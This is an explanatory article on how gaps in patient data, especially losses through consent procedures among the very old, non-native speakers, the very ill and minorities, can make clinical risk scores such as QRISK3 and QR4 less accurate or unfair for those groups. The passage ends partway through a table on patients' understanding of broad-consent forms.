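# How under-representation of vulnerable patients in health datasets can produce discriminatory clinical decision-support systems

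## How patient records become a decision-support system

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians or patients a prediction, a warning or a recommendation about one person's care. Some of these systems apply rules that experts wrote by hand, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Others derive their predictions from past patient records, which are their training data. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* treats these as a separate, AI-based class. People who are poor, very ill, unable to decide for themselves or members of an ethnic minority can be under-represented in the training data, meaning that they make up a smaller share of it than of the patients whom the system will serve. A model trained on such data may make more mistakes about these patients, and their care may suffer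 for no good reason.

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic record systems, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that nearly all of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare (for instance, who is developing sepsis) and to identify high-risk outpatients.

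### An everyday example

General practitioners (GPs) in England usually use a score called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service, recommends it in *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) for people aged 25 to 84 who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. The software uses age, sex, ethnic group, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a list of diagnoses to calculate the patient's chance of developing the disease within ten years. UK guidelines count 10% or more as high risk, and the doctor then discusses diet, smoking and drugs such as statins with the patient.

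*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes how the score was built from the records of 7.89 million patients in 981 English practices and tested on 2.67 million patients in 328 others. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, QR4, developed in the same way. The researchers took 9.98 million adults who had no cardiovascular disease and no statin prescription at the start, and followed each record until a first diagnosis, death, departure from the practice or the end of 2021. About 202,000 of these people developed the disease. The label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, is whether and when each person's record shows the disease.

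The team then fitted a Cox model, a standard tool for data about the time until an event:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

Here h is the rate at which disease appears at time t in a patient with characteristics x, and h₀ is the rate in a reference patient. Fitting the model means finding the weights β that best match who fell ill in the records, and when. Each exp(β) is a hazard ratio, the factor by which one characteristic multiplies the rate. The hazard ratio was 3.18 for a woman of 39 with Down syndrome and 1.45 for one with another learning disability. A second model of the same form covered death from other causes, so that the score would not overstate heart risk in people likely to die of something else first. The weights come entirely from the patients in the file, so people missing from it have no influence on them.

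Testing means running the finished score on patients whose records were not used to fit it. The QR4 team held back a quarter of the English practices for this purpose and added 3.5 million patients from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They checked calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed ones. They also computed the C statistic, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who falls ill sooner. QR4 scored 0.864 for women in England, where random guessing would score 0.5. Because the held-back English practices belong to the same database as the rest, any type of patient missing from the database is also missing from that part of the test, and the score can look excellent without having been checked on such patients.

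Once in use, a system depends on the doctors and hospitals that use it. NICE warns doctors that risk tools may underestimate the risk for some patients, including people with severe mental illness and people treated for HIV. In the United States, ASTP found that most hospitals evaluate their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluate all or most of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device.

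### Where patients drop out

A patient can fail to reach the training data, or reach it in distorted form, at seven points. In order:

1. The patient has to reach care. Gehlert and Mozersky (2018), in *Seeing Beyond the Margins*, point to more than 1.5 million American families living on under two dollars a day plus food stamps, many with no access to health care. People who see no doctor leave no record.

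2. Somebody has to record the care in a system that feeds the dataset. QR4's training data came from practices that used one commercial record system, and a patient joined the cohort only after a year's registration with a practice, so a person who moved on every few months never entered. In the United States the gap is partly geographical. Of 56 studies that trained medical algorithms, more than 70% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed nothing to any of them, according to the Harvard Political Review's *Data Health for Human Health*.

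3. Where the data need consent, somebody has to ask for it. Recruiters who rely on clinic posters and mainstream advertising miss people who are isolated or have no fixed address.

4. The patient has to be able to decide. Dementia, delirium or unconsciousness can rule this out. So, in a milder way, can a consent form, since most of those that US ethics boards supply demand a reading level well above the national average.

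5. The patient has to agree. Some do not, for reasons that run from distrust to unanswered questions, and they differ from those who do.

6. The record has to be complete enough to use. The QR4 team dropped patients who lacked a deprivation score, on the ground that these are often temporary or incompletely registered patients with much else missing. Among those who stayed, people with complete data tended to be older, and were more likely to be female and to have existing illnesses.

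7. The record has to carry the right label. If no doctor has diagnosed a patient's heart disease, the file counts that patient as healthy. For Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland the QR4 researchers had only GP records of who fell ill, with no hospital or death data linked to them. They attribute the score's poorer calibration there to the cases that this missed.

Points 3 to 5 arise only where researchers need permission. At points 6 and 7, the patient may well be in the dataset, but the data describe them slightly inaccurately. Researchers have measured several of these losses separately, but nobody appears to have followed a single set of patients through all seven points. Any account of the whole chain, from a patient's unanswered question to a model's mistake, therefore relies on inference to connect the separate measurements.

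### With consent and without it

Under opt-in, researchers may use a patient's data only if the patient agrees, while under opt-out they may use the data unless the patient objects. Broad consent is a form of opt-in in which one agreement covers many future studies, most of them not yet designed when the patient signs. Biobanks, which store samples and records for later research, often use broad consent. Researchers also do much of their work without asking for consent because the data are de-identified, meaning that someone has removed the names, addresses and other details that point to a person.

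Much of the training data for clinical AI comes from anonymised patient records, which researchers can often use without consent. The QR4 researchers needed no consent from patients for this reason. QResearch, the database behind the QR4 score, links GP records to hospital admissions, cancer registrations and causes of death, and the Oxford team that runs it receives no direct identifiers, according to the Health Research Authority's *QResearch-Oxford Data Linkage Project*. In the United States, the two main sets of rules, the HIPAA privacy law and the Common Rule on research with human subjects, no longer apply once a hospital has de-identified its data. The World Medical Association's main statement of research ethics, the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), also covers research on human material and data only where these are identifiable.

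Consent bias is a systematic difference between the patients whose data researchers may use after a consent procedure and all the patients concerned. It can distort a registry or biobank made up of volunteers, but not a hospital's de-identified records in the same way, because nobody asked those patients for consent. This limits how far consent can explain a skewed model.

Patients can still remove themselves from some such datasets. The University of Oxford tells patients whose practices supply QResearch that they may opt out. England has also had a single national opt-out since May 2018, which the government introduced after an earlier plan for a central database failed because of public distrust. Tazare et al. (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, note that it applies to most research and planning, including highly regulated, de-identified datasets. A dataset built without consent may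 therefore lack people who objected, but it does not lose people because they were too ill to respond or were never approached.

### How protection became exclusion

A vulnerable patient is one at raised risk of being harmed, overlooked or excluded because of illness, age, language, capacity, poverty, minority status or lack of information. Research ethics first took up the word "vulnerable" in *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in the late 1970s. The commission feared that researchers used vulnerable people too much, and the concern that such people might be overlooked or excluded came later. The commission had in mind the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease run its course. It observed that racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions were always within easy reach of investigators,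 and needed protection from being research subjects "solely for administrative convenience".

Ethics committees found that the simplest way to protect vulnerable patients was to exclude them from research. Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and report that many guidelines at first severely restricted the enrolment of potentially vulnerable people, which left them without treatments that had been tested on them. Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis (2025), in *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*, attribute part of the problem to guidelines that framed vulnerability as a defect in the capacity to consent. On that view, people who cannot consent should be excluded. *Research involving adults lacking capacity to consent* calls this exclusion misguided paternalism.

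In 2016 the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, whose guidelines many countries follow, began requiring researchers to justify excluding vulnerable groups rather than including them. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* describes this as the first international agreement to do so. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki also requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. National guidelines have changed less. *Vulnerability in procedural ethics* covers 44 of them and finds that 19 countries take a position on including vulnerable groups. Eight admit these groups only when there is no alternative, four call for equal opportunity to take part, and seven ask for both.

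How much of this applies to AI is a matter of inference. The rules govern studies that enrol people, so they apply to trials, registries and volunteer cohorts but hardly at all to de-identified hospital records. In those records, vulnerable patients are more likely to go missing at points 1, 2 or 6. Lindholm and colleagues also report a well-known objection that once nearly everyone belongs to some vulnerable group, the word "vulnerable" no longer identifies anyone for special protection. For data, the remedy is to specify which patients are missing and at which point they were lost.

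### Three separate claims

The claims that a group is under-represented, that the model works worse for that group, and that the system is discriminatory each need their own evidence. Writers on this subject often go straight from one claim to the next, but any of them can be true without the one that follows.

A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of patients, which one can check without running a model. A group that makes up 1% of patients and 1% of the data is small but proportionately represented. Data can also have other faults. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes minority bias, where one group supplies far fewer cases than another, from missing-data bias, where the gaps in the records are not random, and label bias, where the quality of the labels varies between groups.

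Whether a model works worse for a group depends on its subgroup performance, which is its accuracy measured separately for each group. A group's size alone does not determine this accuracy. Chinese patients made up 1.5% of the people whose data the QR4 team used to build their score, and Caribbean patients 1.0%. Yet among men in England, the C statistic was highest for the Chinese group, at 0.923, and lowest for the Caribbean group, at 0.825. Differences in the make-up of the groups may explain part of the gap, since a model can rank people more easily when their ages vary widely. Patients can also be present in the data and still get poor predictions. The English records included people with Down syndrome, but QRISK3 has no term for the condition. When the researchers added one, along with the other new predictors, 72 of the 1,507 people with Down syndrome in the English test group moved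 from low risk to high.

A system is discriminatory when it puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, and here measurement alone cannot decide, because people disagree about what equality requires. Feng and colleagues contrast two standards. Equal allocation asks whether the system selects the same share of each group:

P(ŷ = 1 | group a) = P(ŷ = 1 | group b)

where ŷ = 1 means that the system flags the patient. Equal performance asks whether it is equally accurate for each group, for example whether it has the same sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it correctly flags:

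P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, group a) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, group b)

where y = 1 means that the patient really has the condition. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another. A flawless model flags 20% and 10%, and so satisfies equal performance while failing equal allocation. Few would call that discrimination. But if the 10% is low only because doctors have under-diagnosed the second group for years, the same figures conceal a real injustice, and equal allocation becomes the better test.

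A well-known American algorithm discriminated against Black patients even though they were included in its data. It estimated patients' need for care from what the health system had spent on them, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Xiaoxuan Liu, quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society*, attributes the lower spending to what patients could afford, not to better health. Adding more Black patients to the data would have changed little, because the algorithm would still have used spending to measure need.

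Gehlert and Mozersky describe a case in which the under-representation, the errors and the harm were all documented. Laboratories told African Americans that they had a raised genetic risk of a heart disorder when they did not, because the reference data included too few people of diverse ancestry to show that the variants were harmless. More diverse reference data could have prevented the misdiagnoses. The failure was in interpreting genetic tests and involved no trained model, but it is close to what people fear from clinical AI.

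## Who is lost when patients are asked for consent

Where researchers need permission to use records, patients drop out at points 3 to 5 of the chain because nobody asks them, they cannot decide, or they do not agree. Most research on consent starts with the people who were asked, so it misses everyone lost earlier. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, a German team (Fischer-Rosinský, Eienbröker and colleagues, 2025) instead took a systematic sample of patients arriving at four university hospitals in late 2022 and recorded what happened to them.

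### A count in four emergency departments

The nurses asked patients for broad consent, using a national form that covers treatment records, health insurance data, and blood or tissue samples. German law at the time offered no other basis for pooling such records centrally. In Berlin, Regensburg and Lübeck, a study nurse approached every fifth patient during working hours. Freiburg sampled every thirtieth patient at any hour, and staff contacted them later by telephone or on the ward.

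| Stage | Patients | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 1,138 | 100% |
| Able to consent, in the nurse's judgement | 553 | 48.6% |
| Reached by a nurse | 535 | 47.0% |
| Consented | 313 | 27.5% |

Half the sample was lost before anyone asked for consent. The nurses judged 353 patients unable to consent and never saw another 232, whose ability to consent is therefore unknown. Another 18 patients were able to consent but left for another facility or went into urgent treatment before they could be asked. Of the 535 patients the nurses asked, 220 refused, and the published figures leave two unaccounted for.

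Among people who received the request, 58.5% agreed, which is a fairly ordinary rate. But refusals account for only 220 of the 825 patients whose data researchers could not use, or about a quarter. A study that reported only the agreement rate would leave out the other 605.

Language was the most common reason patients were unable to consent, cited for 35.4% of the 353. For 21.5%, the reason was failure to understand what the study was and what it involved, which the nurses attributed to things like mental overload and poor attention. Nurses could give more than one reason, and they also cited being under 18 (14.4%), being in isolation (9.1%) and poor general health (7.4%). They wrote in other reasons not listed on the survey form, including terminal illness, poor sight or hearing, and intoxication.

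Some of these reasons are easier to address than others. No form will help a sedated patient decide, but a patient who speaks only Turkish or Arabic may be capable of deciding. The nurses had German materials and could not hold the conversation in several languages, and versions in English, Turkish, Arabic and simple German came too late for the study. The largest single group of patients classed as "unable" might therefore have been able to decide with a translation and an interpreter. The researchers acknowledge that the judgement was also partly subjective, and the share of patients whom nurses classed as unable ranged from 36.3% at one hospital to 66.7% at another.

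The reasons for refusal are also ambiguous. Of the 220 people who refused, about 130 (59.1%) did not feel able to consent at that time. This could be because of pain and exhaustion or because of unanswered questions, and the category does not separate these reasons. Only 16.4% had no interest in the study, and 10.9% turned down research of any kind. About 60 people in these two groups, or 5% of the original sample, were clearly unwilling.

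The consent form is modular, and patients who signed it did not always agree to every module. Among the 225 consenters with complete paperwork, 90.2% allowed the use of future treatment records, 73.8% past insurance data and 65.3% future samples. The last figure is low partly because Regensburg did not offer that module. A project that needs both treatment and insurance data therefore loses more people than the overall consent rate suggests. When asked afterwards what they had agreed to, between 10% and 16% of patients, depending on the module, gave an answer that did not match their form, mostly because they had forgotten agreeing.

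A major limitation of these numbers is that patients in Berlin and Lübeck were asked only a hypothetical question about their data, because the sites did not yet have the approvals and systems to collect real consent. Patients there first agreed to join the study and then answered the hypothetical question, and some found this confusing. People may well answer a real request differently. This limitation affects the refusals more than the language barrier, which would have stopped the same patients whether the request was real or hypothetical.

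### How much depends on the asking

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to pool the evidence. It covers 15 studies in which researchers sought to reuse routine health records, and excludes hypothetical questions and studies that combined consent to use records with consent to join a trial or survey. Across the 13 studies that used only opt-in, 84% of about 72,400 people agreed.

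That average is less reliable than it looks, because rates in the individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99% and two large American studies from around the 1990s supply two-thirds of all the people. In the larger one, interviewers asked parents for consent at the end of a telephone survey about their children's vaccinations, when the parents had already shown they were willing to talk. Counting each study equally, the median rate across the thirteen is 66%.

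Only one study in the review directly compared opt-in and opt-out consent. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital records, and wrote to parents randomly assigned to two groups. They told 564 parents that the linkage would go ahead only if they replied to agree, and 565 that it would go ahead unless they replied to object. The participation rate was 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come from the consent procedure.

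Whether parents took part is little guide to what they wanted. When the researchers telephoned the families afterwards, many had not received, understood or properly considered the letter, and what people had done often differed from what they said they had intended. Under both opt-in and opt-out, most parents did nothing, so the default determined whether they were included. The few who opted in were older, better educated and better off than the rest. Under opt-out, the only difference was that men were somewhat less likely to take part.

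The review contains only one other opt-out study, from Minnesota, where state law let researchers treat silence as agreement and 96.8% of patients stayed in. De Man and colleagues base all their conclusions about opt-out on these two studies, including the conclusion that it yields a more representative sample. They acknowledge this and ask readers to be cautious.

The way patients are asked also matters. In the opt-in studies, 85.5% of people agreed when someone asked them aloud, 90.3% when the form was part of registration or intake, and 56.5% when the request came by post. Reminders seem to help. In the review's table of individual results, 53% agreed in postal studies without reminders and about 61% in those with them. (The review's text gives the second figure as 75.5%, which does not match its own table.) These figures come from different studies with different patients, so some of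 the gap may have nothing to do with the post. Lower agreement by post is still plausible, because patients have to read the letter, decide, sign it and send it back.

*From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (Lutomski and Manders, 2024) describes how the university hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, switched from opt-out to opt-in consent. Under opt-out, fewer than 1% of patients objected, though an internal check had suggested that about nine in ten did not know their data could be used for research. From January 2020 the hospital asked every new patient for consent, first through its online portal and then, if necessary, at the registration desk. By June 2023 it had approached 101,437 people, of whom 65.3% agreed, 7.9% refused and 26.8% never answered.

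Refusals rose from under 1% to nearly 11% of those who gave an answer. Supporters of opt-in can fairly take this as a sign that the old rule had included people who would have objected if they had known. Lutomski and Manders are less sure. Some patients may have been better informed, but others may have misunderstood the question or been in a hurry, and the hospital did not have the budget to find out. The fertility department had the highest refusal rate, 17%, and they suspect that patients there feared for their embryos, although the consent did not cover embryos.

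A good part of the original loss of patients was administrative. Early in the project, staff tried to telephone 700 patients who had not answered the consent question. Many had no working number on file, but 316 of the 363 who gave a decision agreed. That is 87%, close to the 89% among patients who had answered unprompted. Most of the patients reached had missed the question or thought they had already dealt with it. The hospital then made the question more prominent in the portal, trained its desk staff and sent more reminders. The response rate rose from 47% to 73%, while refusals stayed at 11% of answers.

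Local practice may affect consent rates even when sites follow the same protocol. Rusiecka, Stefanicka-Wojtas and colleagues (2026), in *Consent to Medical Data Processing Among Adult Primary Care Patients*, asked 921 patients at three Polish health centres whether researchers could have their vaccination histories, and 61.3% agreed. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of agreeing at one centre were seven times those at the reference centre, while at the third they were less than a tenth of those at the reference centre. No patient characteristic in the study had an effect nearly as large. The researchers did not measure what the centres did differently, so the cause could be the staff, the patients or both. A dataset assembled from many sites can therefore under-represent a whole clinic's patients, possibly because of how the clinic handled consent.

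### Language and origin

The language barrier that kept patients in Germany from answering also lowers the number who agree when a form does reach them. The university hospital in Geneva posted a general consent form to 44,819 former inpatients, and *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) compared the 23% who signed with the 64% who did not reply. Of the patients in these two groups, 29.1% of French speakers had signed, compared with 20.9% of speakers of other languages for which the hospital had a translation and 15.4% of speakers of languages for which it had none. The hospital at first sent the form in French, so patients may not have seen a translation even if one existed.

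At a hospital in Nijmegen, 74% of patients born in the Netherlands consented, against 48% of those born in Turkey, 45% of those born in Morocco and 44% of those born in Syria. The reasons for these low rates seem to differ between groups. A quarter of the Moroccan-born patients refused, three times the Dutch-born share, while only 13% of the Syrian-born patients refused and 43% gave no answer. The hospital provided information only in Dutch and English, which may explain many of the missing answers. Being born abroad does not by itself explain the low rates, since patients born in Britain consented as often as the Dutch-born, and those born in Indonesia almost as often. The hospital had no data on language skills or length of residence, so it could not distinguish language problems from distrust.

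Losses can also differ between ethnic minority groups. In one study from the review, of a breast cancer registry in Auckland, New Zealand, 14.4% of Pacific women were missing for lack of consent, compared with 9.8% of Māori women and 9.9% of women of European descent. A check that combined Māori and Pacific women would have understated the loss of Pacific women.

The starkest figures by race come from a study that asked patients for far more than permission to reuse their records. Takahashi, Wi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system*, report that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, contacted 231,099 of its patients aged 18 to 64 for a study of a respiratory virus, and 4.0% consented. These patients were agreeing to join the study and give samples that a courier would collect from their homes, so the 4.0% is not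 comparable with the rates from Nijmegen or Geneva. The recruitment was closer to that of volunteer cohorts such as UK Biobank.

With age, sex and housing wealth held constant, Black patients had about half the odds of joining that white patients had, and Asian and Hispanic patients had about 40% lower odds than white patients. Housing wealth made more difference among minority patients, where those in the best housing had 1.73 times the odds of those in the poorest, compared with 1.24 times among white patients. Recruiting more minority patients without regard to income would therefore tend to bring in the better-off among them, and a dataset could reach the right ethnic proportions while still missing poor minority patients.

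### Capacity and great age

Patients who cannot decide for themselves are also mostly missing from the research on consent. The Nijmegen evaluation excluded emergency patients, comatose patients, people without mental capacity and children under 16, because each group would have needed a separate procedure. Its 65.3% rate therefore covers only people well enough to answer. In Geneva, where the letters went to everyone who had been in hospital and had a Swiss address, 19.6% of patients with dementia signed, compared with 26.6% of patients without it. The hospital's records do not show who helped the patients with dementia.

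A relative or guardian can sometimes consent on a patient's behalf. In the review, representatives agreed to 82% of opt-in requests and patients to 85%, although the studies being compared had little else in common. Most of those representatives were parents of young children, so the 82% figure is a poor guide to how people decide for a parent with dementia.

Most studies report patients' age, but a single figure for it can mislead. In *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent*, Brütting, Moser and colleagues (2025) studied a German practice with eight GPs. They compared 439 patients seen in 2022 who had given broad consent with the practice's other 4,595 patients, whose records they could use in anonymised form. The consenters were slightly older on average, at 56.2 years against 54.1. People in their seventies made up 19.4% of consenters and 11.4% of the others,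 but people aged 80 and over made up only 5.5% of consenters and 11.1% of the others. A researcher who checked only the mean age, or who counted everyone over 65 as one group, would have missed the under-representation of the oldest patients.

Agreement in Nijmegen peaked at about the same age, at 72% among patients in their sixties, and fell to 54% among those aged 80 and over. Only 6% of these oldest patients refused, less than the hospital's average, but 40% gave no answer. Lutomski and Manders suggest poor sight, poor hearing and mild cognitive decline as reasons, any of which could keep a patient from answering, whether through an online portal or at a busy desk.

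*Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* reports a similar pattern for a request unrelated to research data. Nearly all of the 9,522 patients agreed to the monitoring. Patients aged 75 and over had the lowest refusal rate of any age group (1.3%) but the highest rate of missing or unobtainable consent (3.3%).

The Auckland registry was missing 26.5% of women aged 80 and over, compared with 8.4% of those under 50. Doctors there sought consent in person at the first hospital visit, so very old patients are lost even when consent does not depend on portals or letters. Staff may never have asked some of these women. The registry's data do not distinguish women who declined from those who were not offered the form, and a doctor might well hesitate to bring up research with a frail patient who has just learned that she has cancer.

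### Sicker or healthier?

The Auckland registry also provides the best evidence that requiring consent can distort a medical finding, because researchers later saw the data of the women it had missed. The registry required written consent until 2012, when an ethics committee lifted the requirement and allowed an analysis of everyone. Of 9,244 women with invasive cancer, 10.4% had not consented. Among these women, 13% had cancer that had already spread to other parts of the body (metastatic disease), compared with 3% of those who had consented. About a quarter of the women who had not consented had had no surgery on the original tumour, compared with 4% of those who had. These proportions imply that the consent-based registry included about 90% of all the women but missed roughly a third of those with metastatic disease.

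Five-year survival was 83.2% among women who had consented and 57.1% among the rest. For all the women together it was 80.8%, so the registry had been overstating survival by more than two percentage points. The size of such an error follows from a simple identity:

bias = (1 − r) × (y₁ − y₀)

Here r is the share of patients who consent, y₁ is the average outcome among them and y₀ is the average among everyone else. For Auckland this gives 0.104 × 26.1, or 2.7 points, close to the observed 2.4. (Survival estimates do not combine exactly when some patients have been followed for longer than others.) A high consent rate keeps the error in the overall average small even when the missing patients are very different from the rest, but it does not protect an estimate for women with metastatic disease, a third of whom were absent. Since 2020, New Zealand's register has automatically included all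 newly diagnosed patients, according to the Breast Cancer Register's *For patients and whānau*. Few patients seem to mind. In the regional registers that preceded it, 0.1% opted out between 2012 and 2020, according to *Receipt of mastectomy and adjuvant radiotherapy following breast conserving surgery*.

In the Polish study, consent depended on vaccination status, which the data were meant to record. Among patients who agreed to release their vaccination history, 88.5% said they were vaccinated, compared with 69.1% of those who declined. The figure for the whole sample was 81.0%, so using only the patients who consented would have overstated it by 7.5 percentage points, as the formula predicts. Vaccinated patients still had more than twice the odds of consenting after adjustment for age, sex, health centre, attitudes to vaccines and trust in the health system. The real distortion could be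 larger, because the sample included only people who had agreed to fill in a questionnaire.

In Auckland, the patients who consented were healthier than those who did not, but in the German practice and in Geneva they were sicker. In the German practice, 62.0% of consenters had more than two chronic conditions, against 36.1% of the other patients, and 74.0% had a referral to a specialist, against 44.4%. In Geneva, 39.7% of patients with cancer consented, compared with 25.7% of those without, and patients with heart failure or rheumatoid disease were also more likely to consent. People with a record of drug abuse were an exception and consented less often than average.

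The way the German practice recruited patients may partly explain its results. Medical assistants asked patients who had come for an appointment, and those who consented averaged 15.0 contacts with the practice during the year, compared with 9.2 for the others. Frequent visitors know the staff better and have more chances to be asked. Brütting and colleagues cannot tell how much this matters, because the practice kept no record of whom the assistants approached or who declined. Recruiting at appointments could also help explain the shortage of very old patients if many of them are seen at home, but the study did not examine this.

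Recruitment habits cannot explain the Geneva result, because the hospital wrote to its former inpatients whether or not they were regular visitors. The sicker patients there really were more willing to sign, perhaps because they had more reason to care about research or felt they owed something to the hospital. Patients with metastatic cancer signed as often as cancer patients in general, at 39.5%. Geneva's figures therefore do not support explaining the difference from Auckland by supposing that long-term illness makes people more willing to sign and very severe illness makes them less so. But these patients had survived their stay and were well enough to deal with their post, whereas the women in Auckland had only just been diagnosed.

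In Utrecht, the patients who consented were again the healthier ones. *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* (Zondag, Groenhof and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,730 people whom the university hospital had invited to join a cardiovascular cohort when they first came for assessment. Of these, 41.5% consented, 33.3% did not and 25.2% never responded. The non-consenters had a median age of 71, against 63 for the consenters, and less often had a university-level education. Their median ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 12.7%, against 9.0%. Nearly half of the non-consenters were patients of the geriatric department, and excluding that department narrowed the age gap. The risk comparison is incomplete because the hospital had enough data to calculate the score for 71% of consenters but only 41% of non-consenters.

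The review's own evidence on illness is mixed. Four of its opt-in studies compared the health of consenters and non-consenters. Besides the Auckland study, a Dutch study of people taking an epilepsy drug found that non-consenters were in poorer health and more likely to take antidepressants. An English study of patients with anaemia found no link between consent and bowel cancer. The fourth study, of young people in residential care, found that consenters had stayed in treatment longer, which does not clearly indicate better or worse health.

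None of these teams trained a predictive model on its consenting patients, so the consequences for a decision-support system are an inference. A heart-risk score built on Utrecht's consenting patients would draw on too few of the high-risk patients for whom it matters most. One built on those in the German practice would draw on plenty of chronically ill patients but few who rarely see a doctor. No standard correction, such as assuming that the missing patients are always a bit sicker, would suit both.

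### Men and women

Sex predicts consent even less reliably. Only one of the four opt-in studies that compared the sexes, the English anaemia study, found a difference, with the odds of not consenting about 60% higher for women. De Man and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be men, and readers who see only the abstract will take this as a general finding.

Later and larger studies do not support a general rule about whether men or women are more likely to consent. In Nijmegen, 66% of men and 65% of women agreed. The Polish researchers found no difference, and in the German practice women made up about the same share of consenters as of other patients. In Utrecht, women made up 53.7% of non-consenters and 45.5% of consenters. The American virus study had the opposite pattern, with women making up 71.4% of volunteers and 54.4% of those who did not join.

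Age may be one reason studies disagree about whether women or men consent more often. In Geneva, 21.2% of women aged 18 to 40 signed, compared with 15.6% of men, but among patients aged 60 and over, 33.5% of women signed, compared with 40.0% of men. These differences cancelled out, so the overall share of women was almost the same among signers and non-responders. A hospital with mostly young patients would have reported that women consent more, and one with mostly old patients would have reported that men do.

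Researchers can find such patterns only if they are allowed to look at the records of people who did not consent, and the consent rules that create the problem often forbid this. The German practice could make its comparison because it also supplied anonymised data on all its patients. In Auckland, researchers could look at these records only after an ethics committee changed its mind. Geneva's hospital had a policy against using the data of anyone who had refused, so Bosmani and colleagues had to exclude 2,761 people who had returned the form refusing consent. It is not known whether these people resembled the patients who never replied.

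## Unmet information needs and uncertainty as reasons for not taking part

Most refusals in the German emergency departments came from patients who did not feel able to consent at the time, and unanswered questions may have been one reason. Nursing researchers have questionnaires that measure patients' unmet information needs and uncertainty about their illness, but these were designed to improve care, not to explain decisions about data.

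An unmet information need is something a patient wants or needs to know about the illness or the use of data but has not been told. A patient's uncertainty can take two forms. Illness uncertainty is being unsure what the symptoms mean, whether the treatment will work or what will happen next. Decisional uncertainty is being unsure whether to agree to something, such as an operation or the use of one's records. A patient can have either without the other. Someone with stable diabetes may be unsure whether to sign a consent form, and someone waiting for a biopsy result may sign the same form readily.

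### Measuring needs and uncertainty

In *Unmet Care Needs and Uncertainty in Patients Newly Diagnosed with Breast Cancer*, Chen, Chou and colleagues (2022) measured information needs and illness uncertainty in 128 patients waiting for surgery at a hospital in northern Taiwan. They measured needs with the short form of the Cancer Needs Questionnaire, which covers health information, psychological needs, daily living, care and support, and communication with other people. Patients rate each item from 1 (no need, or not applicable) to 5 (high need).

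The researchers measured uncertainty with a scale that the American nurse Merle Mishel published in 1981. The Chinese version has 25 statements, such as "I do not know what may happen next", which patients rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total between 25 and 125. Fifteen statements measure ambiguity, or how unclear the state of the illness seems, and ten measure how complex treatment and care seem.

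Information was the patients' greatest need, with an average of 3.95 per item against 2.60 for psychological needs, the next highest. Most of all, they wanted to hear their test results as soon as possible. The average uncertainty score was 62.2, which is moderate. It was 69.0 among the 26 patients aged 40 or under and 60.5 among the rest. Younger patients also had greater needs overall, but their need for information was no greater than older patients'. Patients who were more uncertain tended to want more information, although the correlation was only 0.30.

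Chen and colleagues add that young patients often refused to join the study because they were sadder or felt that the time was wrong. They do not report how many refused, so it is unclear how much more often young patients declined, or whether those who declined were the most uncertain. Youth is also not a reliable sign of uncertainty, since earlier studies from Iran and Taiwan, which the team cites, found more uncertainty among older patients.

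Patients who had been to college scored 96.9 for total needs, compared with 74.1 for those who had left school after junior high. This is probably because the questionnaire records only the needs that patients notice and report, rather than because better-educated patients were worse informed. A patient who does not know that there is anything to ask gets a low score. In several of the consent studies, the missing people were less educated or very old, so a high score on a needs questionnaire may not identify them.

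The usual measure of decisional uncertainty is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor published in 1995. Patients rate 16 statements about a particular decision, covering whether they know their options, are clear about what matters to them, have enough support and feel sure of their choice. Researchers who study consent to data use have mostly written their own questions, so their results are hard to compare with those from the clinic.

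### From a missing answer to a missing record

The proposed explanation is that some patients refuse or set aside a hospital's request to use their data because they lack information they need or are too ill to take the request in. Researchers would then have to leave out these patients' records, and a model would be trained without them.

Any part of this account can be wrong even if the others are right. People can sign a form they misunderstand or put it aside for reasons unrelated to doubt, and under some rules their data stay in the dataset even if they never reply.

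There is good evidence that many patients do not know basic facts about what they are agreeing to. For *Secondary research use of personal medical data*, Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues (2020) gave Dutch patients a broad-consent brochure and form in an online survey, then tested 5,258 of them on the contents. They compared the answers with those of 254 patients in an earlier German survey. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

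| What patients had to understand | German patients | Dutch patients |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting brings no immediate personal benefit | 66.9% | 91.6% |
| Data protection is not absolute | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Patients may withdraw | 64.6% | 76.8% |
| Outside researchers may use the data | 31.9% | 59.0% |
| What happens if researchers find something about the patient's health by chance | 65.0% | 54.5% |
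| The range of research that the consent covers | 46.1% | 54.1% |

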